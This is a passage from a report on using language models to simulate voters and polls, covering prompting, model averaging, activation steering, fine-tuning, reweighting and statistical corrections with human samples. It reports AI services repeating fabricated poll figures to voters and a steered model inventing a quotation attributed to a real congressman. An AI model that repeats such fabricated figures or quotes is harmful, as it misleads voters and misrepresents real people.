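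Two hoaxes in 2026 spread poll results that weren't based on any interviews, though no one has reported that either involved simulated voters. In one, in August, the Los Angeles mayor's campaign shared a poll that put her about 12 points ahead, and the *California Post* covered it. ABC News' *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys* (2026) reports that the firm behind the poll, Median Strategies, then admitted making up the results. The *New York Times* and FiftyPlusOne had already excluded the firm's polls because it wouldn't supply basic information about its methods. AAPOR (2026) condemned the hoax and urged journalists to ask how a poll was done, especially when the result is surprising.

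Asking is not always enough to catch fabricated polls. Wedgewood Polls got its numbers into both of those aggregators before FiftyPlusOne examined its raw data, and in October Wedgewood admitted to fabricating the numbers. *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026) reports that Wedgewood called the scheme an "experimental project" to expose weaknesses in polling.

By then, AI products were repeating Wedgewood's figures. Innovating for the Public Good had been monitoring how seven AI and search services answered voters' questions, and its report *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) found the figures in answers about 15 midterm races. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, warned Karpas that leaders may ask an AI system what the public thinks and then repeat its answer to the public as fact. Later models could then learn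 about public opinion from those leaders' statements.

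## Correcting the model: prompts, fine-tuning and mixed models

Labelling a poll as simulated informs readers but doesn't make the result more accurate. Researchers can reduce the skew by rewriting the prompt, combining several models, adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs, or training it further. Developers can also change the text a model initially learns from. Remedies that change the model itself take more work, and researchers have tried few of them on simulated votes.

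### Rewriting the prompt

Adding each voter's ideology greatly reduced GPT-4o's skew in the American simulations, but the votes then followed ideology so closely that labeling errors shift the result almost one for one. If a model mislabels 5 percent of the electorate as liberal instead of conservative, and every persona votes by its label, the Democratic share rises by 5 points. If a fifth of each camp voted for the other party, it would rise by only 3.

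Political labels can also lead models to caricature the people they simulate. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), social media users simulated by a DeepSeek model used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as real users did. In *Political Bias in LLMs*, Münker (2025) gave open models political personas and a questionnaire on moral values. The conservative personas' answers matched those of real conservatives especially poorly.

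Words with no explicit political content can change a model's vote. When Ricciuti asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to choose between Jean-Luc Mélenchon and Marine Le Pen, it chose Mélenchon in all 100 runs. When told to play "a very stupid and ignorant person", it chose Le Pen in all 100. Real personas rarely contain insults, but a persona who left school at 16 may trigger a weaker version of the same association.

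Kang's description of Korean moderates as people who have voted for both camps can introduce a new error when most real moderates back the same camp. Moderates made up about 48 percent of the simulated electorate, so if the prompt keeps them evenly split in a year when 65 percent of real moderates back the progressives, the simulation will understate the progressive vote share by about 7 points.

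Telling the model to answer as the voter and not as an AI removes some of the assistant's commentary, but the model still has to infer how such a voter behaves. Kang's prompt also told the model to vote in line with the profile's orientation. That discourages simulated conservatives from voting for a progressive, although some real conservatives do.

The form of the prompt also affects accuracy. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B the same fact about a group in different forms and measured the Wasserstein distance between its answers and the group's real ones. The distance was 0.138 when the fact appeared as a question and answer, and 0.209 when the prompt told the model to answer "as if" it belonged to the group. Giving every option the same probability would produce a distance of 0.178, so changing the form alone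 was enough to make the model less accurate than uniform guessing.

### Averaging several models

The signed error of an average is the average of the signed errors, so mixing models helps when their errors point in opposite directions. Two sets of results from earlier simulations show how much difference this makes. The Korean errors are in the progressive share of the vote for the two main candidates, and the American ones are in the Republican share:

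| Election | Errors of the single models, in points | Error of an equal mix |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2025 | Qwen3 +6.8, EXAONE −12.9 | −3.1 |
| United States, 2024 | GPT-4o −3.0, Llama −5.4, Qwen −9.5, DeepSeek −14.6 | −8.1 |

The Korean mix is more accurate than either model and predicts the right winner, which EXAONE alone did not. The American mix is less accurate than GPT-4o or Llama alone, because all four models erred towards the Democrats. Averaging models that err in the same direction cannot beat the best of them. When two models err in opposite directions, an equal mix beats the better one only if the larger error is less than three times the smaller. For example, errors of +3 and −12 average to −4.5, which is worse than the better model's +3.

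Averaging models, like averaging polls, can't remove an error they all share. If the shared lean is 6 points towards the Democrats, a mix of a hundred models will still be about 6 points too Democratic.

Ricciuti's tests of models voting without a persona suggest that models often lean the same way. In the German contest, each of the four models gave the left-wing candidate at least 94 percent of the votes it cast. Italy was the exception, with left-wing shares of 100, 72, 49 and 23 percent. These votes reflect default stances, not simulated electorates, but they show that a researcher could rarely expect the models' leans to cancel out.

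Unequal weights can improve a mix of models. Giving Qwen3 about two-thirds of the weight would have removed the Korean error, but no one could have known that before the count. In the parliamentary elections of 2020 and 2024, Qwen3's error had been in the opposite direction, towards the conservatives, so weights that fit one election can make the prediction for the next one less accurate.

### Steering the model's internal activity

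A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. Changing those numbers while the model writes can change the political slant of its output without retraining it. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) did this with three small open models in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*.

They first looked for a pattern in the activations that tracks ideology. They prompted the model to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians, nearly all of them members of the 2019–2021 Congress. They recorded the activations x of each attention head, a component that carries information from one part of the text to another. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 of these heads. For each head, they fitted weights θ so that the weighted sum θ·x predicted the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, a standard measure of ideology based on votes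 in Congress that runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

The best heads ranked politicians left out of the fitting with a correlation of about 0.85, compared with about 0.15 when the scores were shuffled. The same weights also ranked 400 news outlets by slant, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.80, so they seem to capture something more general than politicians' scores that the model may have memorised.

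To steer the model, Kim and colleagues changed the activations of the most predictive heads at every step of writing:

x′ = x + α · σ · θ

Here σ is how much that head's activations normally vary, and α sets the direction and strength of the push. A positive α should make the text more conservative and a negative α more liberal, which generally happened across 1,134 short essays on nine issues. The correlation between α and the essay's slant was 0.61 for Llama 2 and about 0.4 for the other two models. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion. When α was above 30 or below −30, the text became incoherent or incomplete.

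*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a similar method moved Llama 3.1 8B in the intended direction on the Political Compass test with each of the 11 wordings the researchers used.

Simulated votes are harder to steer. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) applied the method to three models playing "a liberal" or "a conservative" choosing between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The liberal personas voted for Biden at every steering strength. When the conservative personas were steered to the right, two models moved slightly towards Trump, but Llama 2 became more likely to choose Biden.

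Zhang suggests that vote choice may depend on other internal patterns, or that the persona fixes the model's position too firmly for steering to change it. The choice of personas also makes this a hard test, since nearly all real liberals would have voted for Biden. Moderates would be more informative, because their simulated votes could shift in either direction.

Steering can damage a simulation less obviously, by leading the model to invent quotations. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B. When steered left, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with praise for comprehensive coverage. When steered right, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed the words to a real Republican congressman, who had apparently never said them. A debate among steered personas could contain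 many such quotations.

The direction of the push also did not always determine which side the model took. Tam's model opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way she pushed it. Removing the partisan component altogether left some answers neutral, some leaning left and at least one leaning right.

A researcher correcting a simulated electorate this way would also have to choose α, and would need real data to know which value is right. Using one value for all personas shifts every group in the same direction, so it couldn't correct a simulation in which rural voters came out 8 points too liberal and urban voters 8 points too conservative. A left-right direction is also a poor fit for countries with many parties. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single axis can confuse different political concepts.

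### Training on real survey answers

Fine-tuning on survey data has the best measured results of these remedies. Suh and colleagues built the SubPOP dataset from 3,229 multiple-choice questions in the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. It records how 22 groups, such as Republicans, college graduates and people in the South, answered each question. This makes about 70,000 pairs, each matching a group with its answers to one question.

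The training works as follows:

1. The model reads the group's description and a question with lettered options.
2. The model assigns a probability to each letter.
3. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the shares of real people in the group who chose each option.
4. The algorithm adjusts a small set of added weights to bring the two closer, leaving the original model unchanged.

The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

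D = Σ h(a) · ln[h(a) / m(a)]

where h(a) is the share of people who chose answer a and m(a) is the model's probability for it. If a group splits 60 to 40 and the model predicts 90 to 10, D is 0.31. At 70 to 30 it is 0.02, and it reaches zero only at 60 to 40. The training therefore penalises a model for ignoring the minority. If the target were the group's most common answer alone, the ideal prediction would be 100 to 0.

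Suh and colleagues tested the models on about 500 questions from other waves of the same panel, many on topics absent from the training data. The table shows the average distance from the real answers:

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt, no fine-tuning | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
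| Reduction (%) | 39 | 40 | 37 | 32 |

The abstract reports a reduction of up to 46 percent, but these averages give at most 40 percent. That is still a large improvement, and the models improved about as much on 133 questions from another organisation's survey. Two samples of real respondents differ by about 0.031 on the main test. Excluding that difference, which fine-tuning could not be expected to remove, the fine-tuned models closed between 41 and 49 percent of the gap.

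The gain extended to groups outside the training data, such as age groups. SubPOP has none, yet fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on it closed an average of 45 percent of the gap for age groups, almost as much as for the groups it was trained on. The fine-tuned model also used the group's description. Its answers for people with one level of education were closer to those of real people with similar schooling than to those of people with very different schooling, which was not the case before fine-tuning.

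The most encouraging result for political simulation is that fine-tuning made the model's errors more even between the parties. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B's Wasserstein distance was 0.196 from Republicans and 0.172 from Democrats. Afterwards, the distances were 0.105 and 0.099. Because the measure has no sign, it doesn't show whether the remaining errors still lean left.

These models predicted opinions, not votes, and only for groups defined by one attribute at a time. They also learned from past answers, so a model trained to match what young men said in old surveys could keep reproducing those opinions after young men had changed their minds. More data would improve overall accuracy, but slowly. Training on a random quarter of SubPOP gave over 70 percent of the improvement from the full dataset, and the researchers estimate that Mistral would need 25 times the full dataset to reach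 a distance of 0.07.

A researcher with only a small pilot survey can still gain from this approach. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared prompting, statistical correction and fine-tuning on a survey about COVID-19 misinformation. They judged how well each method reproduced overall averages, individual answers and the relationships between variables. Fine-tuning gave the best balance across these measures, but its accuracy varied between subgroups. It might therefore do little to improve simulated answers for supporters of a party with few supporters in the pilot.

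Fine-tuning can also blur similar positions. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) found that fine-tuned models separated ideologies better overall but had difficulty telling similar ones apart. That would matter in a country where two left-wing parties compete for the same voters. Giving the fine-tuned models explicit instructions brought little further improvement.

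### Training a model to prefer the party line

Researchers who want committed partisans sometimes go further and train the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The usual method is direct preference optimisation. For a preferred answer c and a rejected answer r, it increases

β · [ln(π(c)/π₀(c)) − ln(π(r)/π₀(r))]

where π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and β controls how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. The model improves its score by making the preferred answer more likely, the rejected one less likely, or both.

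Van Mulders and colleagues used this method for the parties in their simulated Flemish coalition talks. They argue that a model trained only on party answers picks up a partisan style but keeps its tendency toward neutrality, which reappears when an opponent pushes back. They included evasive answers among the rejected ones to try to remove that tendency.

Preference training of this kind has no target percentage. If the preferred answer in every pair is the party line, the model can't learn from the data that a fifth of the party's supporters disagree with it. That may suit the simulation of a negotiator who speaks for a party, but it is a bad way to simulate the party's voters. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) trains models on each party's most common survey answer, which leaves out the minority even when it is 45 percent of the party.

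Nobody has cleanly measured how much exaggeration preference training adds. Van Mulders and colleagues did not run the talks without it, so we don't know how much it contributed to the parties' firmness or the invented clauses. Exaggeration also occurs without preference training. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) gave base models life stories, often longer than 20,000 tokens, and compared the resulting partisans with real ones. One of its simulations overstated partisan bias by more than 50 percent. To measure the effect of preference training, researchers could ask a party model the same survey questions before and after the training, and compare both sets of answers with those of the party's real supporters.

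The training may also affect behaviour outside politics. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* tested its models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal dispute. In two published examples, models trained on Democratic and on Republican answers differed in how far they sided with the writer of the post. The researchers chose these examples because the models differed, so they show that such differences can occur but not how often.

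### Using a base model instead

Switching to a base model avoids the assistant's habits without any further training. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on questions from a large American election survey, the base versions of three model families landed near the political centre, while their post-trained versions landed near strong Democrats. However, a base model's erratic answers can hide a political lean, and the study also found signs that post-training made the models' positions more consistent.

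In a broader comparison, assistants matched human answers better than base models overall. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas. A score of 100 means a perfect match with the distribution of human answers, and 0 means no better than giving every option equal probability. The best assistant, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and the best base model scored 15.9. The base version of Qwen2.5 72B scored 13.3, and its post-trained version scored 27.6. In some smaller models, the base version did better.

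The advantage of post-training depended on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are evenly spread. Post-training improved the score by up to 40 points where nearly everyone agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew. It disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, and above that the base models were better.

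For a question with two options, answered by shares p and 1 − p, the entropy is

H = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

and it equals 0.8 when the split is about 76 to 24. Nearly every competitive election is closer than that. Strong partisans, who split about 97 to 3, have an entropy of only 0.19. If the pattern holds for votes, an assistant should be the better simulator of strong partisans and a base model the better simulator of independents. A researcher could test this by assigning the two kinds of persona to different models.

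That prediction is an extrapolation, because most of the benchmark's questions were not about voting. Hu and colleagues also read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the assistants to write out percentages, because each kind of model did best that way. Someone who asks an assistant for a single vote may see a larger loss of variety.

### Rebalancing the training text

The most thorough remedy would be to train a model from scratch on politically balanced text. Feng and colleagues shifted existing models by continuing their training on partisan text, but they did not train one this way or use it to simulate an election. If post-training creates much of the lean, balancing the pretraining text would not remove that part.

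Equal amounts of left-wing and right-wing text would not give a faithful electorate anyway, because the balance can be right overall and wrong within every group. Take an invented corpus with 2,000 left-wing and 1,000 right-wing documents, and a model that learns each group's politics from the documents its members wrote. The developer deletes half the left-wing documents at random:

| | Real left-wing share (%) | Documents before, left and right | Simulated share before (%) | Documents after, left and right | Simulated share after (%) |
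|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 55 | 60 and 10 | 86 | 30 and 10 | 75 |
| Farmers | 35 | 20 and 40 | 33 | 10 and 40 | 20 |

The simulated nurses are still 20 points too left-wing, and the farmers, who were nearly accurate before, are now 15 points too right-wing. To fix both, the developer would need to know who wrote each document and how well those writers represent their group. Anyone with that information about a group's real opinions could fine-tune on it directly.

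Any choice of balance is also political, because a developer has to decide which documents count as left-wing, whether parties deserve equal space or space in proportion to their votes, and whether a well-supported claim about climate change needs an opposing document. Kim and colleagues point out that balance and fairness differ. Some researchers want models to represent a broad range of views, while others want them to give more room to views that powerful institutions have shut out.

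A simulation's developer can try to match a stated population, but a general-purpose model serves users in many countries, and no single mix of training text can match all their electorates.

### Even-handed assistants and committed partisans

Companies train assistants to treat both sides fairly, but a simulation may need one that argues unfairly for hours. Münker blames this training for the poor match between simulated and real conservatives, and Zhang suspects it of making conservative personas unstable, though neither isolated its effect. Hu and colleagues came closer, estimating that post-training directly adds 6.5 points to simulation scores, probably because the model follows instructions better, and takes away 1.7 by reducing the variety of its answers. On that evidence, post-training helps more than it hurts on average, but the loss falls on the questions where opinion is divided,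 which matter most in politics.

Tam found that post-training disconnects a model's partisan knowledge without erasing it. She identified five internal features of Llama 3.1 8B that respond to recognisable partisan talking points. All five were inactive in the post-trained version on her 84 prompts. Stimulating individual features changed the base model's text but left the post-trained model's text balanced. The post-trained model's text did change in her other experiment, where she pushed much harder along the whole partisan direction.

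A developer can give one model different behaviours for different uses. Van Mulders and colleagues kept a single copy of Gemma unchanged and loaded a small set of extra weights for each party when that party spoke. Suh and colleagues' survey training also adds weights of this kind. An organisation could keep its public assistant even-handed and load a tested set of weights for imitating voters only when it runs simulations.

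This arrangement requires a model that lets outsiders add weights, and it also makes abuse easier. Kim and colleagues warn that the same techniques could produce deliberately slanted output, and someone could release a party-trained model as if it were an ordinary assistant. Users of closed commercial models still have to rely on prompts for role-play, and the company's standard of even-handedness may rule out one-sided answers even on request.

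## Correcting simulated results with data from people

A researcher who can't retrain a model can still correct its results using official statistics or real people's answers. The easiest correction is to change how much weight each persona gets in the results.

### Reweighting the personas

Post-stratification gives each answer a weight equal to its group's share of the population divided by the group's share of the sample. Pollsters rely on it because some kinds of people answer surveys more readily than others. Suppose a simulation contains too many graduates:

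| | Share of population (%) | Share of personas (%) | Real support (%) | Simulated support (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 40 | 60 | 58 | 62 |
| Others | 60 | 40 | 44 | 54 |

Real support is 49.6 percent, and the simulation gives 58.8 percent. Reweighting lowers the simulated figure to 57.2 percent, which removes 1.6 of the 9.2 points of error. The remaining 7.6 points come from wrong answers within the two groups, which reweighting does not change.

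Reweighting usually helps silicon samples less than it helps polls, because the researcher chose the personas. In *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, Song and Hong (2026) compared a million Korean personas released by the chip company NVIDIA with official statistics on sex, age and province. Against the population register for April 2026, no group defined by those three variables was off by more than 1.81 percentage points. That mismatch alone could shift a yes-or-no result by at most 1.81 points, so any larger error must come from personas answering differently from real people of the same sex, age and province.

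The mismatch also varied with the official source, and was only 0.56 points against the 2024 census of Korean nationals. Song and Hong cite an earlier Korean study of election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic error. Verasight went further and weighted by past votes for the 2026 midterms, but its simulated margins were still 5.7 points too Republican.

### Measuring the error on a small human sample

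Prediction-powered inference corrects the answers themselves. The researcher interviews a small random sample of people and has the model answer as each of them. The model also answers as a much larger group from the same population, whose details are known but whose opinions are not. Then

corrected estimate = mean of the large synthetic group + mean of (human − synthetic) in the small sample

Suppose a model generates 10,000 synthetic answers, and 58 percent of them support a policy. In interviews with 500 people, 49 percent support it, but the model's answers for those same people show 57 percent support. The model overstates support by 8 points in this group, so subtracting 8 from 58 gives a corrected estimate of 50 percent.

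The same sum can be written as 49 + (58 − 57), the human result plus the difference between the two synthetic averages. If the model adds 8 points to everyone's support, those points appear in both averages and cancel. The remaining 1-point difference suggests that the 500 people were, by chance, slightly less supportive than the population. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) traces this logic to the difference estimator, an older technique in survey sampling.

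A corrected estimate can still be less precise than the human sample alone. If human and synthetic answers have the same variance v and a correlation of ρ, the standard error, which measures the typical chance error, is

SE = √(v/N + 2v(1 − ρ)/n)

where N is the size of the large group and n is the number of people interviewed. For a nearly even split, v is 0.25. The 500 people alone give a standard error of 2.2 points. With a correlation of 0.6 the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.1 points, a small gain. With a correlation of 0.3 it is 2.7 points, so the researcher would have done better to ignore the model. The break-even correlation in this example is about 0.53.

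Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid this loss by multiplying every synthetic answer by a weight λ, which is 0 when the model is useless and 1 in the original method. For an average, *FAB-PPI* (2025) gives the weight as

λ = Cov(human, synthetic) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(synthetic)]

and the researcher estimates it from the small sample. In the example, the estimate becomes 49 + λ(58 − 57):

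| | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error with full weight (points) | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Best weight λ | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Standard error with best weight (points) | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Corrected estimate with best weight (%) | 49.6 | 49.3 |
| People needed for the same precision without the model | 761 | 547 |

With the best weight, even a weak model helps a little. A useless one does almost no harm, because λ falls to about zero.

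The correction works only if the small and large groups represent the same population. Suppose a language model invented the details of the 10,000 personas and made them too liberal, so that they show 58 percent support instead of the 55 percent that properly drawn personas would show. The corrected estimate would then be 50 percent when it should be 47, and the human answers can't be used to detect this error because they come from other people. Li and colleagues found that model-written personas shift the vote in this way. Any bias in the human sample, such as the bias in polls before the 2026 midterms, also carries over into the corrected estimate.

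### How much precision the correction adds

So far the measured gains from language models are small. Wei and Zhu took 83 questions from two large American surveys, one on opinions and one on health, and used more than three million census-survey records as the large group. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier answers made the surveys about as precise as ones with 7 to 12 percent more respondents. The best language models added less than 3 percent. Unlike conventional models, though, they need no earlier answers to the same question. GPT-5-mini predicted how people rate their own health about as well as a conventional model trained on 1,000 respondents.

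Political attitudes were among the harder things to predict. The personas didn't include party or ideology because the census survey doesn't record either. Adding them would make the synthetic answers more accurate, as the vote simulations showed, but the researcher would need this information for the large group as well as for the people interviewed. This is a serious obstacle because official records usually lack the details that best predict a vote.

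Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the correction with 100 human answers to each of three questions, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. They used four fairly small models and several ways of prompting and fine-tuning them. Giving the synthetic answers full weight reduced precision as much as discarding 32 to 43 percent of the human sample, on average. With the best weight, the average gain was between 1 and 7 percent. On the Supreme Court question, the best weight averaged about 0.05, so the estimates came almost entirely from the human answers.

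They also tested how to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning the model and correcting it, and found that the error was smallest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for the correction. Using the same answers for both would invalidate the correction, because a model's error is smaller on answers it has learned from than on other people's.

Correcting a survey's overall result can make the results for some groups less accurate. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction to the diet survey, the error fell in six of the seven groups they examined but rose among women, from 4.6 to 7.3 percent of the true value. A campaign interested in women's votes would need to interview enough women to estimate a separate correction for them.

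### Learning the correction from earlier questions

Researchers sometimes have human answers only to earlier questions, not to the one they are studying. For such cases, Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, use the model's past errors to correct the new result. For each earlier question, the researcher subtracts the simulated result from the human one. Adding the average gap to the new simulated result gives a corrected estimate, and the spread of the gaps gives a range. If past gaps averaged −4 points and mostly fell between −12 and +4, a simulated rating of 60 becomes an estimate of 56, with a range of roughly 48 to 64. The full method widens this range to allow for sampling error.

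This requires assuming task exchangeability, which means that the order of the earlier questions and the new one doesn't affect the statistical pattern of the tasks and their data. In practice, the researcher must have no reason to expect the model's error on the new question to differ systematically from its earlier errors.

Tan and Zrnic tested the method on the American National Election Studies, using ratings that Bisbee and colleagues had collected from GPT-3.5. Each task was to estimate the average rating, from 0 to 100, that Democrats, Republicans or independents gave to one of 11 political and social groups. Tan and Zrnic measured the errors for all 33 averages in 2016 and used them to set ranges for the same averages in 2020. These ranges contained the real average 97 percent of the time, against a target of 85 percent. Ranges calculated as if the synthetic answers were real contained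 it 3 percent of the time.

However, the median range spanned 29.8 points, which is narrow enough to tell a loved group from a hated one but too wide to detect most changes between elections. Reusing each group's 2016 rating might have predicted its 2020 rating better, but Tan and Zrnic don't make that comparison.

In a second test, GPT-4o simulated approval of the president among supporters of his own party and of the other party. They estimated its errors from ten Pew surveys and used them to correct its results for the two latest, from July and autumn 2024. The corrected ranges contained the real approval rates in all eight combinations of survey and region. This is encouraging, but Joe Biden was president during both of those surveys and six of the ten earlier ones, so the method wasn't tested on a new president.

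A correction learned from past elections is unreliable if the model's skew changes from one election to the next. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B play respondents to the 2012, 2016 and 2020 election studies. Its votes were 8.3 points too Republican in 2012 and 4.7 points too Republican in 2016, but 1.4 points too Democratic in 2020. A researcher who used the average error from the first two elections to correct the third would have added 6.5 points to the Democratic share, increasing the error from 1.4 points to 7.9. GPT-4o's skew also changed direction between 2016 and 2020 when Yu and colleagues gave it simple personas.

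Tan and Zrnic prove that their guarantee weakens gradually as the new task differs more from the old ones, and they let the researcher give more weight to the most similar tasks. But the researcher can't know how much the new task differs until people have answered the new question. The method also needs at least 19 earlier tasks to guarantee 90 percent coverage, and hardly anyone has 19 comparable elections. A researcher can reach that number by counting states or groups separately, but this doesn't help much because all the states in one election share whatever was peculiar to that year. Kang's adapter, trained on five Korean elections, has the same problem.

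### Voting rules that tolerate wrong ballots

When artificial voters help make a real decision, the organisers can also choose how to count the ballots. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024; published in *EPJ Data Science* in 2026) compares counting rules using a vote in Aarau, Switzerland, where residents decided which of 33 local projects to fund. Each voter distributed ten points among at least three projects. Six language models then voted as 505 of the residents, using those residents' survey answers about their background, politics and priorities.

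The usual rule funds the most popular project, then the next, until the money runs out. The method of equal shares divides the budget equally among voters and funds a project when its supporters can pay for it from their shares. With 1,000 voters and 50,000 francs, each voter gets 50 francs, so 40 supporters can fund a project costing 2,000. Phragmén's rule is also designed for proportional representation.

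The artificial ballots matched the real ones poorly, reproducing on average under 6 percent of the real ballots' preferences between pairs of projects. Yet under the two proportional rules, the artificial and real electorates agreed on the outcome about 70 percent of the time, by the same kind of measure. That was 31.6 percent higher than under the usual rule. Equal shares funds more projects, which makes agreement easier, but the advantage was still 22.8 percent when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners.

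Their explanation is that cheap projects need few supporters and win under equal shares almost regardless of who votes. When 80 percent of the human voters were removed, 84 percent of the winners stayed the same. This stability protects the outcome from bad ballots, but it also makes agreement on the winners weak evidence of how well the model represents anyone. Filling in the ballots at random and counting them the same way would show how much of the 70 percent agreement comes from the rule alone.

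A simulation of a national election must use the country's actual voting rule, and that rule affects how much a skew matters. A 3-point skew moves about three seats in a 100-seat proportional parliament, but it can change the winner of a close presidential race.

### Which details to give the personas

Qi and colleagues also measured the errors that Llama and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made in simulating each group's vote. They used every respondent who had voted for a major party and had a complete profile of race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. There were 3,793 such people in 2012, 1,978 in 2016 and 5,141 in 2020.

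For the 2020 election, both models matched about 85 percent of individual votes, and Claude's total was only 3.1 points off. But its male personas were 10.6 points too Republican and its female personas 3.5 points too Democratic. In all three elections, the simulated gender gap was about three times the real one. When a profile contained only a gender, Claude gave the same vote in all 20 repetitions, which supports the idea that models exaggerate differences between groups by always choosing the most likely answer.

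Leaving out a detail sometimes helped. The table shows the average error across the groups defined by each detail in 2020, in percentage points:

| Detail left out | Claude, before | Claude, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 7.1 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Education | 4.8 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Race | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 6.9 |

Removing gender from the profiles reduced Claude's gender gap from 3.6 to 1.3 times the real one. A gap remained because the rest of the profile still held enough information to produce it. Removing race moved Claude's simulated vote among Black respondents from within a point of the real vote to 18.5 points too Republican. None of these changes significantly reduced the accuracy of individual votes, so a researcher who checked only that accuracy would have missed the effects on groups.

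When Qi and colleagues told Claude to avoid under-representing the voting preferences of the persona's racial or ethnic community, its largest error for any racial group in 2020 rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points. The 25.8-point error was for Native Americans, a group of only 89 people, but the largest error for any racial group also more than doubled in 2012. Taking the majority of five votes per persona made no significant difference, because Claude voted the same way every time for more than 99 percent of personas.

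Removing gender might not help with another model or in another country, and a researcher can find out only by comparing the personas with real voters. Both models had probably learned the results of all three elections in training.

### What a simulation adds when people are needed anyway

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, count a model as worth r respondents if its predictions are, on average, as accurate as a random sample of r people. They asked 16 models to predict the percentage of people choosing each answer, rather than to simulate individuals. On 250 poll questions from October and November 2026, after the models were trained, the models were worth between 7 and 49 respondents. Combining all 16 was worth 50, only one more than the best model alone, because the models mostly make the same errors.

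If a model's estimate is as accurate as r interviews, averaging it with n real interviews using the best weights gives the accuracy of n + r interviews. Adding the best model to a poll of 500 people is therefore equivalent to interviewing 49 more, and it lowers the standard error from 2.24 to 2.13 points. This simple average only reduces the model's skew, which prediction-powered inference would remove. If the model is 8 points too Democratic, the combined estimate is 0.7 points too Democratic.

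For one national number, the model replaces at most about 50 interviews, but it can add much more to estimates for small groups. When Bang and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 a question's real overall result and asked for the breakdown by group, its estimates became as informative as surveying 163 people in each group, up from 27. Combining its estimate with answers from 25 real members of a group was as informative as surveying 186. For an evenly split question, that would cut the standard error from 10 points with the 25 people alone to 3.7. The model makes similar errors about a group and about the whole public, so knowing the true overall result removes much of both.

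This seems to conflict with the exaggerated gender gaps that Qi and colleagues found. The format may explain the difference, since each persona in Qi's study cast a single vote, while Bang and colleagues asked for percentages. The group results also come mainly from one American pollster. Accuracy was uneven too, and in a larger set of older questions, the worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error.

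For a fixed budget, results are more accurate when people answer every question. With 50 interviews per question, adding Fable 5.2 gave results as accurate as those from 81 respondents. When 100 people answered half the questions and the model answered the rest, with the human answers in its prompt, the results were as accurate as those from 72 respondents.

### An order of checks

These results suggest an order of work for someone running a political simulation:

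1. Look for a recent poll on the same question. For 44 questions that a pollster repeated within five weeks, the earlier result alone was worth 286 respondents, while models without it were worth 18 to 86.
2. Compare the personas with current official statistics, and reweight them if they differ.
3. Interview a random sample of people, including enough from every group that matters to the conclusion, and have the model answer as the same people.
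4. Use a small part of that sample to calculate the signed error in each group and to test whether leaving out a detail reduces it. Agreement between models is no substitute. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93 percent of the time.
5. Fix the model and the prompt, then use the rest of the sample for the correction, with the weight λ estimated from the data.
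6. Compare the model's average for the interviewed people with its average for the large group. If the two differ by much more than chance allows, the groups probably don't represent the same population, and the human result alone is safer.
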